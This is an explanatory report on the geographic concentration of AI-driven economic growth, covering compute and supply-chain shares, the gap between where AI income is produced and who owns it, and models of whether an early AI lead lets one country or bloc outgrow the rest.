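# Geographic concentration of AI-driven growth and who holds a stake in it

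## Where AI income arises and how ownership moves it across borders

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) earn money by selling the use of their models, the trained programs that write text and software, answer questions and carry out tasks. Most of these companies are in a few countries, as is most of the world's *compute*, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. *Leading countries* are those with frontier AI companies (those whose models are among the most capable of their time) or large AI data centres. The main ones are the United States and China. Most countries are *outside countries*, which have neither frontier companies nor a large share of compute.

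If AI stays a useful tool among others, this lopsidedness may matter no more than the fact that two firms make most of the world's large airliners. It would matter much more with *transformative AI*, AI that can do most work now done by people and so greatly speeds up economic growth. Income that workers everywhere now earn could then go to whoever owns the machines. Economists and governments therefore want to know where AI income will arise and who will have a claim on it. The two can differ, because someone in Nairobi can own shares in a company in California.

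### One dollar through the chain

The World Bank's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a maize farmer in Brazil who photographs a diseased plant and asks a chatbot on her phone what to do. The app's developers may work in India. They probably built it on a US company's model, which runs on chips that one firm designed in the United States and another made in Taiwan, using Dutch machines and perhaps Chinese minerals. If the farmer pays a dollar for the advice, someone at each stage of that chain receives part of it.

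The application company keeps the first part and pays a fee to the model company, usually by the *token*, the small unit of text or data that models process. Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, has published accounts ahead of a planned public sale of shares, and these help show where the money goes next. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.95 billion, most of it from customers' use of tokens, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) calculates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the same quarter. A little under 60 cents of each dollar Anthropic received therefore went to the people who own and run computers, though some of that presumably paid for training new models rather than answering customers. Other costs exceeded the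 remaining revenue. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports an operating loss, so any operating profit for shareholders would have to come in later years.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, notes in *AI Chip Owners* that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. Most of the money spent on computing therefore goes to cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that five US firms, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Firms of this size are known in the industry as *hyperscalers*. They pay for buildings and chips long before they collect rent on them, so much of what customers pay covers money the hyperscalers have already spent. The World Bank cites projections that the same five firms will invest about $775 billion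 in 2026, more than Argentina's annual output.

The cloud company spends some of its share near the data centre, on electricity, cooling water and wages for the crews that build and run it. It spends a large part on chips. US firm Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest with their own designs, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). These firms design chips and pay others to make them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes almost every leading AI chip, etching the circuits and then joining the finished silicon to stacks of fast memory in a single package. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea are leading makers of the memory. Only ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines TSMC needs to project the finest circuit patterns onto silicon, and each costs at least $220 million.

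The supply chain starts with mines and refineries. According to the World Bank, in 2025 China produced 99% of the world's processed gallium and mined 69% of its rare earths, while the Democratic Republic of Congo mined 52% of its tantalum, a metal used in components inside advanced chips. Even US chipmakers rely on China for more than 5% of the equipment and materials they receive, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026).

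Having the raw material does not bring a country much AI income. Guinea has the world's largest reserves of bauxite, the ore that yields gallium as a by-product. In 2022 it exported 81.5% of its bauxite to China, where the ore is processed and the income from gallium arises.

A company's headquarters can also be a poor guide to where its work happens. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) splits the AI supply chain into 137 elements and records, for each of 47 countries and territories, which elements its firms supply and which take place there. Swiss-headquartered companies supply nine elements, but only one of them takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese firms supply one element, but four take place in Vietnam, including the assembly and testing of chips for foreign customers. Neither count covers who owns the companies. A Swiss company with factories in Asia could belong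 largely to American pension funds, and most of its profit would then go to them.

### Countries that host chips and countries that rent them

Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through packaging plants in Taiwan, so customs records can be used to track them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, based on these records, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself. The remaining 18% or so has gone to other countries. Citing the same research, 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the US share of new compute was higher in the first half of 2026, at 78%. China's share is larger when measured by number of chips, at about 18%, but many of its chips are weaker models.

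China's share is the least certain of these numbers. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, based on known computing clusters instead of trade records, put China's share at 15% in May 2025 and the United States' at about three-quarters. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips were smuggled into China through 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute. The American lead is too large for errors of that size to overturn.

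Total computing capacity is also growing quickly. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. An outside country whose share stays constant therefore gets far more compute each year than the year before. Its companies may have plenty of compute and still send nearly all the rent abroad.

The companies that make the models are about as concentrated as the chips. In a chart that Poleg drew from a public database, the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute behind frontier models. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, with a second rank that includes Mistral in France and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. Chinese firms earn less than their place in this list suggests. Epoch AI estimates that China's six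 leading AI firms take in about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Irwin and colleagues use the terms "Compute North" and "Compute South" from Lehdonvirta and colleagues (2024). Countries in the Compute North have AI chips on their territory and get priority in using them, and their governments have legal authority over the chips, including the power to tax and regulate. Countries in the Compute South must rent computing as an imported service, so a hospital or bank there depends on a foreign company and that company's government to keep the service running.

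Even so, renting is often the sensible choice. The World Bank argues that most developing countries will find it much cheaper to adopt and adapt existing AI than to build their own. Many are doing so. Middle-income countries account for a large share of the world's AI use despite investing little, according to a report by the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, summarised in CADE's *New US report links artificial intelligence to renewed economic divergence*. AI use is therefore distributed differently across countries from the income AI generates.

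### GDP, GNI and a stake abroad

National accounts have two measures that separate the place of production from the people who get the income. *Gross domestic product* (GDP) is the value of what is produced inside a country, whoever owns the producers. *Gross national income* (GNI) is the income the country's residents receive. To get from the first to the second, one adds what residents earn from abroad and subtracts what foreigners earn in the country:

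GNI = GDP + income received from abroad − income paid abroad

Take an outside country that produces 100 a year. Its residents own 5% of a foreign AI company, and the company pays out 400 to its shareholders. GDP stays at 100, since nothing new happens inside the country. The residents' dividends are 5% of 400, or 20, so GNI is 120. Now let the company's home government take a 15% *withholding tax*, which it deducts from dividends before they leave. The tax on 20 is 3, and the residents end up with 117. (Statisticians book the tax as a transfer abroad, so in the official accounts GNI strictly remains 120 and the 117 appears as "gross national disposable income".)

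The same stake could make up for a loss at home. If AI took away some of the country's export business and its GDP fell to 90, dividends of 10 after tax would restore its residents' total income. A stake of just under 3% would be enough. The total might hide considerable hardship, because the people who lost their work may not own the shares.

Hosting foreign machines has the opposite effect. Suppose the country has no shares abroad, and a US cloud company builds a data centre there that adds 10 a year to production, ignoring wear on the machines. Of that, 2 goes to local wages and taxes, and 8 is profit for the American owner. GDP rises to 110, but GNI only to 102. A government that judges its AI policy by GDP would therefore overstate how much residents gain from the data centre.

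Companies can also shift profits on paper. Irwin and colleagues note that multinationals transfer ownership of software and other intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax countries. The profit is then recorded in the affiliate's country, where little of the work may have been done.

How much ownership matters depends on the *capital share*, the part of national income that goes to owners of capital rather than workers. If income is 100 and the capital share is 40%, owners get 40 and workers get 60. Transformative AI could raise that share substantially, and for a country outside the main AI hubs, the capital may be abroad. Suppose a Kenyan firm replaces bookkeepers it pays 10 a year with a foreign model it rents for 6. The firm's profit rises by 4, but Kenya's GDP falls by 6 unless the bookkeepers find other work, because GDP includes their wages but not the fee to a foreign supplier, which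 is an import.

A 5% stake like the one above is *portfolio equity*, shares held as an investment without control of the company. Statisticians usually treat stakes above 10% of the votes as direct investment. For portfolio equity, GNI includes only dividends, so when an AI company keeps its profits to buy more chips, the shareholder's part of those profits is not counted. The shareholder may still get richer as the share price rises.

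That sort of gain appears in the *net international investment position*, which is what a country's residents own abroad minus what foreigners own in that country. If the AI company's market value is 8,000, the 5% stake is worth 400. If the residents have no other foreign assets and foreigners own assets worth 300 in the country, the net position is plus 100. A 50% rise in the share price lifts it to plus 300, with no change in GDP or GNI. As long as AI companies spend what they earn on growth, foreign shareholders' gains will mostly appear in this measure, and a fall in the share price can wipe them out before anyone has received a dividend.

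### Four ways for AI income to reach an outside country

1. **Cheaper goods.** AI lowers the cost of something the country buys, such as software, medicines or legal advice, and competition forces sellers to pass on the saving. Residents can then buy more with the same money, even if they own nothing abroad. The gain shrinks if AI also pushes down the price of what the country sells.
2. **Local production.** Firms in the country use AI to produce more, or they supply the AI industry itself, with minerals, chip assembly or applications. GDP rises, and GNI rises with it to the extent that residents own the firms and do the work.
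3. **Ownership.** Residents, pension funds or the state hold shares in foreign AI companies and receive dividends or a rise in value. They must first save or borrow the money to buy the shares, so the true gain is whatever the shares earn beyond the next best use of that money.
4. **Tax or transfer.** The government taxes AI services where its residents use them, as Irwin and colleagues propose with a levy on tokens, or a leading country or an AI company hands over part of its income. A tax that the seller passes on in higher prices comes largely out of the residents' own pockets.

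Two questions follow from these channels. The first is where AI income will arise, which depends on whether production gathers in the leading countries or whether cheaper goods and local production carry enough of the gains elsewhere. The second is who will have a claim on that income, through shares or the power to tax. A country outside the leading group could produce little AI income itself and still receive a good share of it, but only if it gets its claim in time and the leading countries keep honouring it.

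## The view that an early lead will grow until one country dominates

The most extreme view is that nearly all AI income will arise in a single country. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, makes the case in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), though he calls his conclusions "lightly held". In his scenario, the leading country outgrows the others for long enough that they become a negligible share of the world economy, without it fighting a war or breaking a treaty.

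### Growth that speeds up with size

In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially. If two countries both grow 3% a year and one starts with twice the output of the other, it still has twice the output a century later. Transformative AI (Davidson's term is "artificial general intelligence") could change this by letting a country turn output into workers. A rich country today can build more factories but can't build the people to staff them. Once AI and robots do the work, it can spend part of each year's output on more chips and robots, which increase the next year's output. The growth rate would then rise as the economy grew. Davidson's argument depends on this acceleration, and he acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

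He illustrates accelerating growth with this equation:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Y0 is a country's starting output, t is the number of years, and k sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows at twice the rate. If k is 0.0005, an economy with an output of 20 starts out growing at 1% a year, and one with an output of 10 at 0.5%.

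| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| 50 | 40 | 13.3 | 3 |
| 90 | 200 | 18.2 | 11 |
| 99 | 2,000 | 19.8 | 101 |

In year 100 the equation gives the larger economy infinite output, so it can only describe a phase that ends when growth reaches physical limits. Davidson accepts this, and he expects the laggards to catch up afterwards unless the leader has used its time ahead to secure a permanent advantage, which he suggests it could find in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, and a country that captured most of the rest could stay ahead for good.

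The effect of a head start depends on how fast growth eventually gets. At 3% growth, a country whose economy is 50% bigger than its rival's is about 14 years ahead. If both follow the same accelerating path and output comes to double every two years, 14 years is enough for seven doublings, so the leader's economy will be 128 times larger than its rival's. If output never doubles faster than every 14 years, the leader's economy will be at most twice as large.

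### Why the leader would need half the world

The equation assumes that each country grows in isolation. Countries that trade share inputs and ideas, so their growth depends on the size of their trading bloc. Suppose the economy of 20 faces three economies of 10 that trade freely enough to grow as one economy of 30. By year 50, the three have a combined size of 120, while the economy that started at 20 has reached 40. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if it went alone, the rest of the world could outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

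Davidson thinks a country that leads in AI could come to dominate the world economy. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and a similar increase would take the United States to about 70%. This is a weak precedent, because Britain's rise took four centuries, and going from about 1% to 8% displaces far less of the world economy than going from 25% to 70%. A bloc looks more realistic, since the United States and its allies already produce just over half of world output. On Davidson's rough figures, the United States, the EU, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5%, so if any one of them left, the others would fall below half.

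No country makes everything it needs. Without machines from the Dutch company ASML, the United States would have to rediscover decades of engineering before it could make more advanced chips. Davidson argues that a leader with over half of world output could withstand losing trade. If trade stopped and every country's output fell to a third of its previous level, the leader would keep its share, and at the growth rates he considers, it would soon make up the loss. It could also stop trading gradually, or threaten to stop in order to get better terms.

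That answer assumes the damage is spread evenly. Suppose the leader produces 60 units and all other countries together produce 40. If only the leader's output falls to a third, it produces 20 units to the others' 40 and loses its majority. Who suffers more would depend on who controls the bottlenecks, several of which are in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and China.

Davidson also considers whether a bloc might hold back for fear of setting a precedent. If 51 people out of 100 band together and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. The 51 might foresee this and prefer that nobody start. He doesn't think this fear would stop a bloc that shares an ideology, or a single country, whose government can prevent half its economy from breaking away.

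### Copying, and why it might stop working

The objection that troubles Davidson most is *technological diffusion*, the spread of a technology from its developers to others who copy, buy or learn it. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades because they could adopt what others had invented. AI has spread in the same way. When OpenAI announced o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, the announcement alone gave rivals hints that made similar systems much easier to build. Customers who buy access to a model can also train their own models on its answers, which is called *distillation*. Similarly, anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to learn how it works.

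To prevent diffusion, a government would have to forbid its own companies from making profitable sales worldwide. Each sale enriches the seller and the buyer, but the buyer's country also learns something from it, which the seller has no reason to care about. Davidson therefore concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the world only with "a concerted and well-coordinated effort" to block diffusion. He can imagine a small group doing this after a coup, or a US-led bloc doing it to hold back authoritarian countries. He doubts that a democracy would choose to make itself and its friends poorer for a larger share of world output.

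Davidson also expects diffusion because most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States. The most profitable use of American AI would therefore often be to direct production elsewhere, for instance by teaching workers in a German factory to build robots with the machines they already have. Those robots would then build the next generation, also in Germany. He expects most manufacturing to happen outside the United States even if American AI has a big lead.

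Germans might not get the income. If several American AI companies competed for the work, German firms might keep most of the gain. A single AI company could charge a monopoly price and take most of it, and over time American firms might buy the factories. In each case, the output would count in Germany's GDP and the German government could tax it, but if American firms owned the factories, the profit would no longer count in Germany's GNI.

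Some commenters on the essay thought Davidson had overrated copying. One argued that leaks, spying and reverse engineering happen at human speed. If AI let the leader do research a hundred times faster, a German engineer who took apart a new robot would still need months to understand it, and by then it would be obsolete. Secrets would also be easier to keep, because AIs inside a data centre would do the research and few humans would know anything worth passing to a spy.

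Davidson replied that the German engineer would have AI too. Copying starts with more clues than inventing does, so AI that speeds up inventing should also speed up copying. The two of them traced their disagreement to how good the followers' AI would be at the time. If research runs a hundred times faster than normal, a follower six months behind is missing progress that would once have taken 50 years. Davidson conceded that this might be too much to make up.

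A single company might also try to outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson supposes that the company owns $1 trillion of machines and factories, that the rest of the world owns about $400 trillion, and that the company keeps its monopoly on the best AI for nine months. To overtake the rest of the world, it would have to double its physical capital every month. He would bet against this happening, though less confidently than when he first wrote the essay. If it did happen, who the company's shareholders were would matter more than its nationality.

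### RAND's model of gaps that close or widen

Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the US research organisation RAND, has turned the dispute into a formal model. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, divides the world into a leader and a follower and tracks three gaps between them: how good their AI is (technology), how widely they use it (deployment), and how much hardware they have to run it on. He measures each gap as the logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so zero means parity. The leader gets a temporary head start in all three. Once that fades, the gaps evolve as follows:

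- Yearly change in the technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap
- Yearly change in the deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap − a penalty if deployment outruns hardware
- Yearly change in the hardware gap = μ × income gap + λh × hardware gap

The three λ terms describe how each gap changes on its own. A negative λx means the follower copies faster than the leader pulls away, and at −0.14 half the technology gap closes in about five years. A positive λx means better AI helps its owner build still better AI, which researchers call an *intelligence explosion*. The other terms connect the gaps, because companies learn from running AI at scale (β), people find more uses for better AI (ρ), and a richer country buys more hardware (μ).

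A lead can therefore grow even while the technology leaks. If hardware is plentiful and λx is negative, the gaps widen whenever βρ is greater than λxλz. Suppose λx and λz are both −0.2, which makes the threshold 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, and the combined gap eventually shrinks by about 10% a year. If β and ρ are both 0.3 and copying is just as fast, the product is 0.09, and the gap eventually grows by about 10% a year.

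A chip shortage slows everyone down, but it can also protect the leader, who earns more and so can outbid the follower for the available chips. In this case, the gaps widen if βμ is greater than λx(λh + μ). If λx and λh are both −0.2 and μ is 0.1, any β above 0.2 is enough. Sytsma chose a μ of 0.1 to represent a wartime-scale mobilisation, with about a tenth of GDP going into AI infrastructure. If μ were 0.01, β would have to exceed 3.8, but he caps β at 1.

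Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years, split evenly among four lengths of head start and two speeds at which investment responds to higher productivity. With a six-month lead and fast investment, the gaps closed in 20.2% of runs. In 52.8%, the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's by year 20, which requires a growth advantage of about 26 percentage points a year. The other 27.0% were diverging but had not reached that ratio, and the average lead in runs of this kind was only about 30% after 20 years.

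| Head start | Gaps close, fast investment | Hundredfold gap, fast investment | Gaps close, slow investment | Hundredfold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 45.8% | 23.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 52.8% | 22.2% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 56.6% | 20.0% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 62.0% | 20.2% | 58.4% |

Sytsma does not read the table as a better-than-even chance of extreme dominance, because the results depend on the ranges he chose for his parameters. He drew each uncertain parameter evenly from a wide range, which for λx ran from −0.30 to 0.50. Five-eighths of that range is positive, and in his equations a positive λx always leads to divergence, so his choice of range alone meant that more than 60% of the runs would diverge. If he had ended the range at 0.10, only a quarter of the draws would have been positive.

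The upper limit of 0.50 rests on three guesses. Sytsma supposes that automated research makes software progress four times faster, that half of this progress counts towards the quality of AI in the economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader after rivals have copied what they can. He therefore assumes the strength of diffusion, which Davidson and his commenters disagreed about. This assumption drives the results, since λx was positive in 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Sytsma's equations are also linear, so catching up gets no easier as the gap grows. He notes that if it did, some of the runaway cases would settle at a very large but finite gap.

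The comparison between rows holds up despite these doubts. A longer head start made the extreme outcomes more common, but the share of runs that converged stayed at around a fifth. In the model, then, a two-year lead is no more likely to become self-reinforcing than a three-month lead, but it grows further if it does.

### Acting early or late

Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times richer. In what he calls full-stack denial, the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and supply chains, which slows the leader's research and its use of AI. In ecosystem containment, the follower and its partners use technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of their markets.

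Neither denial nor containment did much against an intelligence explosion. Strong denial prevented a hundredfold gap in 11.5% of these runs and delayed it by about a year in the others. Containment prevented it in fewer than 1%. Starting strong denial earlier, when the gap was still small, raised its success rate to about a quarter. Without an intelligence explosion, denial begun at the same fivefold gap prevented a hundredfold gap in 30% of runs when weak and 93% when strong, though there were only about 80 such runs.

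Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. His results support this for an intelligence explosion, but less so for the slower kind of divergence, where strong denial worked three times as often as weak denial and was only slightly less effective after a modest delay. Most outside countries couldn't attempt denial at any strength because, like Kenya and unlike the Netherlands, they don't control anything the leader needs.

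In the model, the two blocs don't trade goods, and "income" means what each bloc produces. Cross-border ownership could make the gap in what people receive much smaller. Suppose the leader produces 100 and the follower 1, with equal populations, and AI does all the work, so the proceeds of the leader's production go to whoever owns its AI. If the follower's residents own 5% of that AI, they receive 5 from abroad on top of the 1 they produce. The gap in production is still a hundredfold, but the gap in income is 95 to 6, about sixteenfold.

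### How far behind the copies are

The time that *open-weight* models take to match the best closed models is a rough and partial measure of how fast AI spreads. Some companies publish their models' *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with enough compute can download these models and run them without the developer's permission.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures each open model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached its score on an index of many tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several of the main open models released since 2024 were between two and six months behind when they came out. Developers tend to claim smaller gaps. According to Chris McGuire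 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Moonshot called its earlier Kimi K3 comparable to the best American models, while Raschka puts it 95 days behind at release.

Other measurements give longer lags. In *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI estimates that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026, up from about three in an October 2025 estimate. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) gives 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. Lee and Barry (2026) put the lag in hacking skills at six to seven months in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, was about eight months behind the American leaders.

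The estimates differ partly because they rely on different tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds that open models lag by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The private tests are more trustworthy because a developer can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident. Overall, the models anyone can download are probably three to ten months behind the frontier.

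This is very fast by the standards of earlier technologies, and it counts against the idea that the leaders are already increasing their lead. But a lead can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. If AI improves at a constant exponential rate and a follower stays four months behind, the leader's capability remains a constant multiple of the follower's. If progress speeds up, those four months contain more improvement and the multiple grows. At the commenters' hundredfold pace, even Kimi's 93 days would amount to about 25 years of normal progress. These comparisons also leave out models that companies keep private, and an intelligence explosion would begin with those.

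Being able to download a model also doesn't mean being able to earn money with it. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, published GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Z.ai's revenue in all of 2025 was $105 million, less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue in one quarter of 2026. Users of a free model may benefit a good deal from it, but they still need chips to run it, and many poorer countries are slow to put new technology to productive use.

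### What chip controls have done

American chip policy is the nearest thing to the deliberate effort that Davidson describes. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The restrictions appear to have affected the amount of compute in China more than the quality of its models. Despite smuggling, China has only about a seventh as much compute as the United States, yet its best open model is about three months behind on Raschka's measure.

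One explanation is that export controls restrict the movement of chips more than the spread of ideas. A laboratory with few chips can still read published research and distil other companies' models. In Sytsma's terms, the controls widen the hardware gap and make it harder for Chinese firms to serve customers at scale, but they don't stop knowledge from crossing the technology gap. That would fit with the low revenues of Chinese AI firms, though lower prices and a weaker home market for software could also explain them.

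The effect may be growing. Ahmed (*Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind, as export controls combine with a crackdown on distillation. Only months earlier, Chow (*As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, 2026) and the Associated Press (*As the world debates the risks of AI*, 2026) had both described China as closing the gap. It will take several more rounds of releases to tell whether the trend has turned.

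Even a nine-month lag would be much shorter than Davidson's argument requires. The controls are aimed mainly at one rival, while American companies sell AI services to most of the world and Amazon gives away the weights of a model about six months behind the best. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban affecting open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Outside countries are vulnerable mainly because the best models they can run without anyone's permission come from a handful of Chinese companies, which could stop publishing their weights at any time. If that happened, the best American alternative would leave these countries about three months further behind.

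## The view that capital will flow to leading countries and poorer ones will adopt late

The record of open-weight models suggests that knowledge of how to build AI spreads within months, but robots, data centres and power stations spread only where someone will pay for them. Some economists therefore expect countries that don't lead in AI to fall behind even if nobody keeps secrets from them. They think investors will put their money into rich countries, where AI will earn more, and that employers in poor countries will be slow to buy machines that replace low-paid workers.

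### Why investors pass over poor countries

Textbook theory, by contrast, predicts that capital will flow from rich countries to poor ones. Each extra machine adds less to output than the one before it, so capital should earn most where it is scarcest. In *Why Doesn't Capital Flow from Rich to Poor Countries?* (1990), the economist Robert Lucas calculated how much more it should earn in India than in the United States. The average American had about 15 times the income of the average Indian. If the only reason was that Americans had more capital to work with, and owners of capital received 40% of income in both countries, the return on capital in India should have been about 58 times the American one (15^1.5). Investors did not rush to India as this would predict, which economists call the Lucas paradox.

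Differences in skill explain much of the gap in returns to capital. Lucas estimated that an American worker produced as much as five Indian workers with the same capital, and correcting for this cuts the gap from 58-fold to about fivefold. The gap almost disappears if skilled workers also make the people around them more productive, but he doubted this explanation because it assumes that no knowledge crosses borders. He also considered the risk that borrowers in a poor country will default and its government will let them, but the same puzzle existed in the colonial era, when imperial powers could enforce contracts. He finally suggested that a colonial power or a local elite might keep capital out on purpose, since scarce capital means high profits for its owners and low wages for everyone else.

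Later researchers disagree about which explanation matters most. *Why doesn't Capital Flow from Rich to Poor Countries?* (Alfaro, Kalemli-Ozcan and Volosovych) attributes the pattern of 1970–2000 mainly to weak institutions, and estimates that foreign investment in Peru would quadruple if its institutions were as good as Australia's. *The Marginal Product of Capital* (Caselli and Feyrer, 2006) finds that capital earns much the same in rich and poor countries, which would leave no paradox to explain. It concludes that poor countries have less capital because they use it less efficiently, lack the other inputs it needs, and get low prices for their output relative to the cost of machines. Both findings can be true, because bad courts and corrupt officials reduce what a factory earns. The pattern is also older than Lucas's data. *Where did British Foreign Capital Go?* (Clemens and Williamson,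 2000) shows that very little British capital went to poor, populous countries before the First World War.

AI could weaken one of these barriers. If poor countries lack capital mainly because they lack skills, and AI supplies the skills, they should become better places to invest. In Lucas's example, making an Indian worker as productive as an American with the same capital would multiply the return on capital in India by 5^0.6, or about 2.6, before any new investment. AI would help much less in a country where investors fear confiscation or the power fails daily.

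### When it pays to replace workers

Even a firm that can get capital may not want to automate. In *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, Zeira (1998) modelled inventions that save labour but require more capital. He concluded that only countries with high productivity adopt them, because wages there are high enough to make saving labour worthwhile. Adoption then makes those countries even more productive, which widens the gap between countries.

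For example, a workshop with ten employees might consider buying a machine that would let two of them do all the work. The machine costs $100,000 and loses a tenth of its value each year. If the owner could otherwise earn 3% on the money, the machine costs $13,000 a year and saves eight wages, so buying it saves money wherever workers earn more than $1,625 a year. If the owner could earn 7% elsewhere, the yearly cost rises to $17,000 and the threshold to $2,125. In a country where workers earn $2,000 a year, the owner would buy the machine at 3% but not at 7%.

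An AI boom in rich countries could therefore delay automation elsewhere by offering investors better returns, even if nobody withheld the technology.

### Seventeen regions and one pool of capital

The most detailed attempt to put numbers on this comes from Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye (2026), in *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power*. They divide the world into 17 regions, each with its own population, taxes and level of productivity. People work, save and retire, and their savings go into a single world pool of capital that moves to wherever it earns most. Leaving aside fossil fuels and the split of workers into three skill groups, each region produces:

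Output = productivity × capital^α × labour^(1−α)

The exponent α is the capital share. Every year, each region can keep the technology it used in 2017 or switch to a frontier technology with a higher α, and it chooses whichever produces more. In this model, transformative AI means that the frontier α rises about ten times faster than in recent decades. For the United States, it rises from 34% in 2017 to 60% in 2050, compared with 37% in the baseline.

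Faster progress delays adoption in most regions, because the frontier technology requires more and more capital just as capital becomes expensive. The dates below use the United Nations' 2024 population projections.

| Region | First adopts, baseline | First adopts, transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2018 | 2018 |
| Western Europe | 2018 | 2022 |
| Russia | 2018 | 2034 |
| China | 2024 | 2042 |
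| Southeast Asia, Bangladesh, Nepal and Sri Lanka | 2065 | 2092 |
| India, Brazil, Middle East, sub-Saharan Africa | Not by 2100 | Not by 2100 |

China delays adoption because its labour is cheap. In 2017, a unit of effective labour there cost about a fifth as much as in the United States. China adopts once productivity growth has raised wages enough. In this scenario, the United States produces 25.3% of world GDP by 2100, compared with 14.4% in the baseline. GDP per head in sub-Saharan Africa falls from 5.9% of the American level in 2017 to 1.6% in 2100, compared with 4.6% in the baseline.

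Most of that widening comes from American growth. In the paper's projections, transformative AI more than doubles US output in 2100 relative to the baseline, while sub-Saharan Africa's output is 23% lower. Output per person in the region would still rise from about $3,500 in 2017 to $9,300 in 2100, after adjusting for inflation, but without transformative AI it would reach about $12,100.

Interest rates account for most of the African loss. Investors move capital until it earns the same return everywhere. Ignoring taxes, that return is α × output ÷ capital, minus depreciation, where α is capital's share of output. The world return in 2050 is 2.8% in the baseline and 7.4% with transformative AI. With an α of 0.28 and depreciation of 5% a year, sub-Saharan Africa can hold capital worth 3.6 years of output at the lower return but only 2.3 years at the higher one. That decline would cut the region's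 output by about 16%, compared with 20% in the full model.

The boom adds little to world production at first. In 2050, US GDP is 90% above the baseline, but world GDP is only 2% above it. *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI* (Benzell and Ye, 2024), which used an earlier version of the model, found that US GDP in 2050 would be 71% higher and world GDP virtually unchanged. Capital is scarce in both versions partly because people in adopting countries expect to be rich later and so save less. The shortage eases over time, and by 2100 world output in the newer paper is 23% above the baseline.

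Several assumptions push the results towards late adoption. Benzell and colleagues take their productivity paths from long-run projections in which sub-Saharan Africa does not catch up with the United States at all, which keeps its wages low and automation unprofitable. Each region also makes a single choice for its whole economy, so a bank in Lagos can't adopt AI unless every farm in sub-Saharan Africa does too. The model also has only one product, which rules out gains from cheap AI-made imports.

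Other assumptions are cautious. US growth in the transformative case averages about 4.7% a year to 2050 and 2% after that, far below the rates in Davidson's scenario, so the gap doesn't depend on explosive growth.

### What savers in late-adopting countries would earn

These figures all measure production. Anyone whose savings are in the world pool earns the higher return, wherever they live. Benzell and colleagues calculate national income and asset holdings but report them only for the baseline, so they don't show what savers in India, China or Africa would receive under transformative AI.

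The baseline suggests that China's extra income from foreign assets could be very large. In 2050, Chinese residents own $518 trillion of assets, while the capital at work in China is worth $308 trillion. Most of the $210 trillion difference is presumably invested abroad. The full $210 trillion would earn roughly $6 trillion a year at the baseline return of 2.8%, and $15.5 trillion at 7.4%. The extra $9.7 trillion would offset most of the $10.7 trillion that China loses in GDP. This estimate is rough because some of those assets are claims on China's own government, and because people would save and invest differently if they expected an AI boom.

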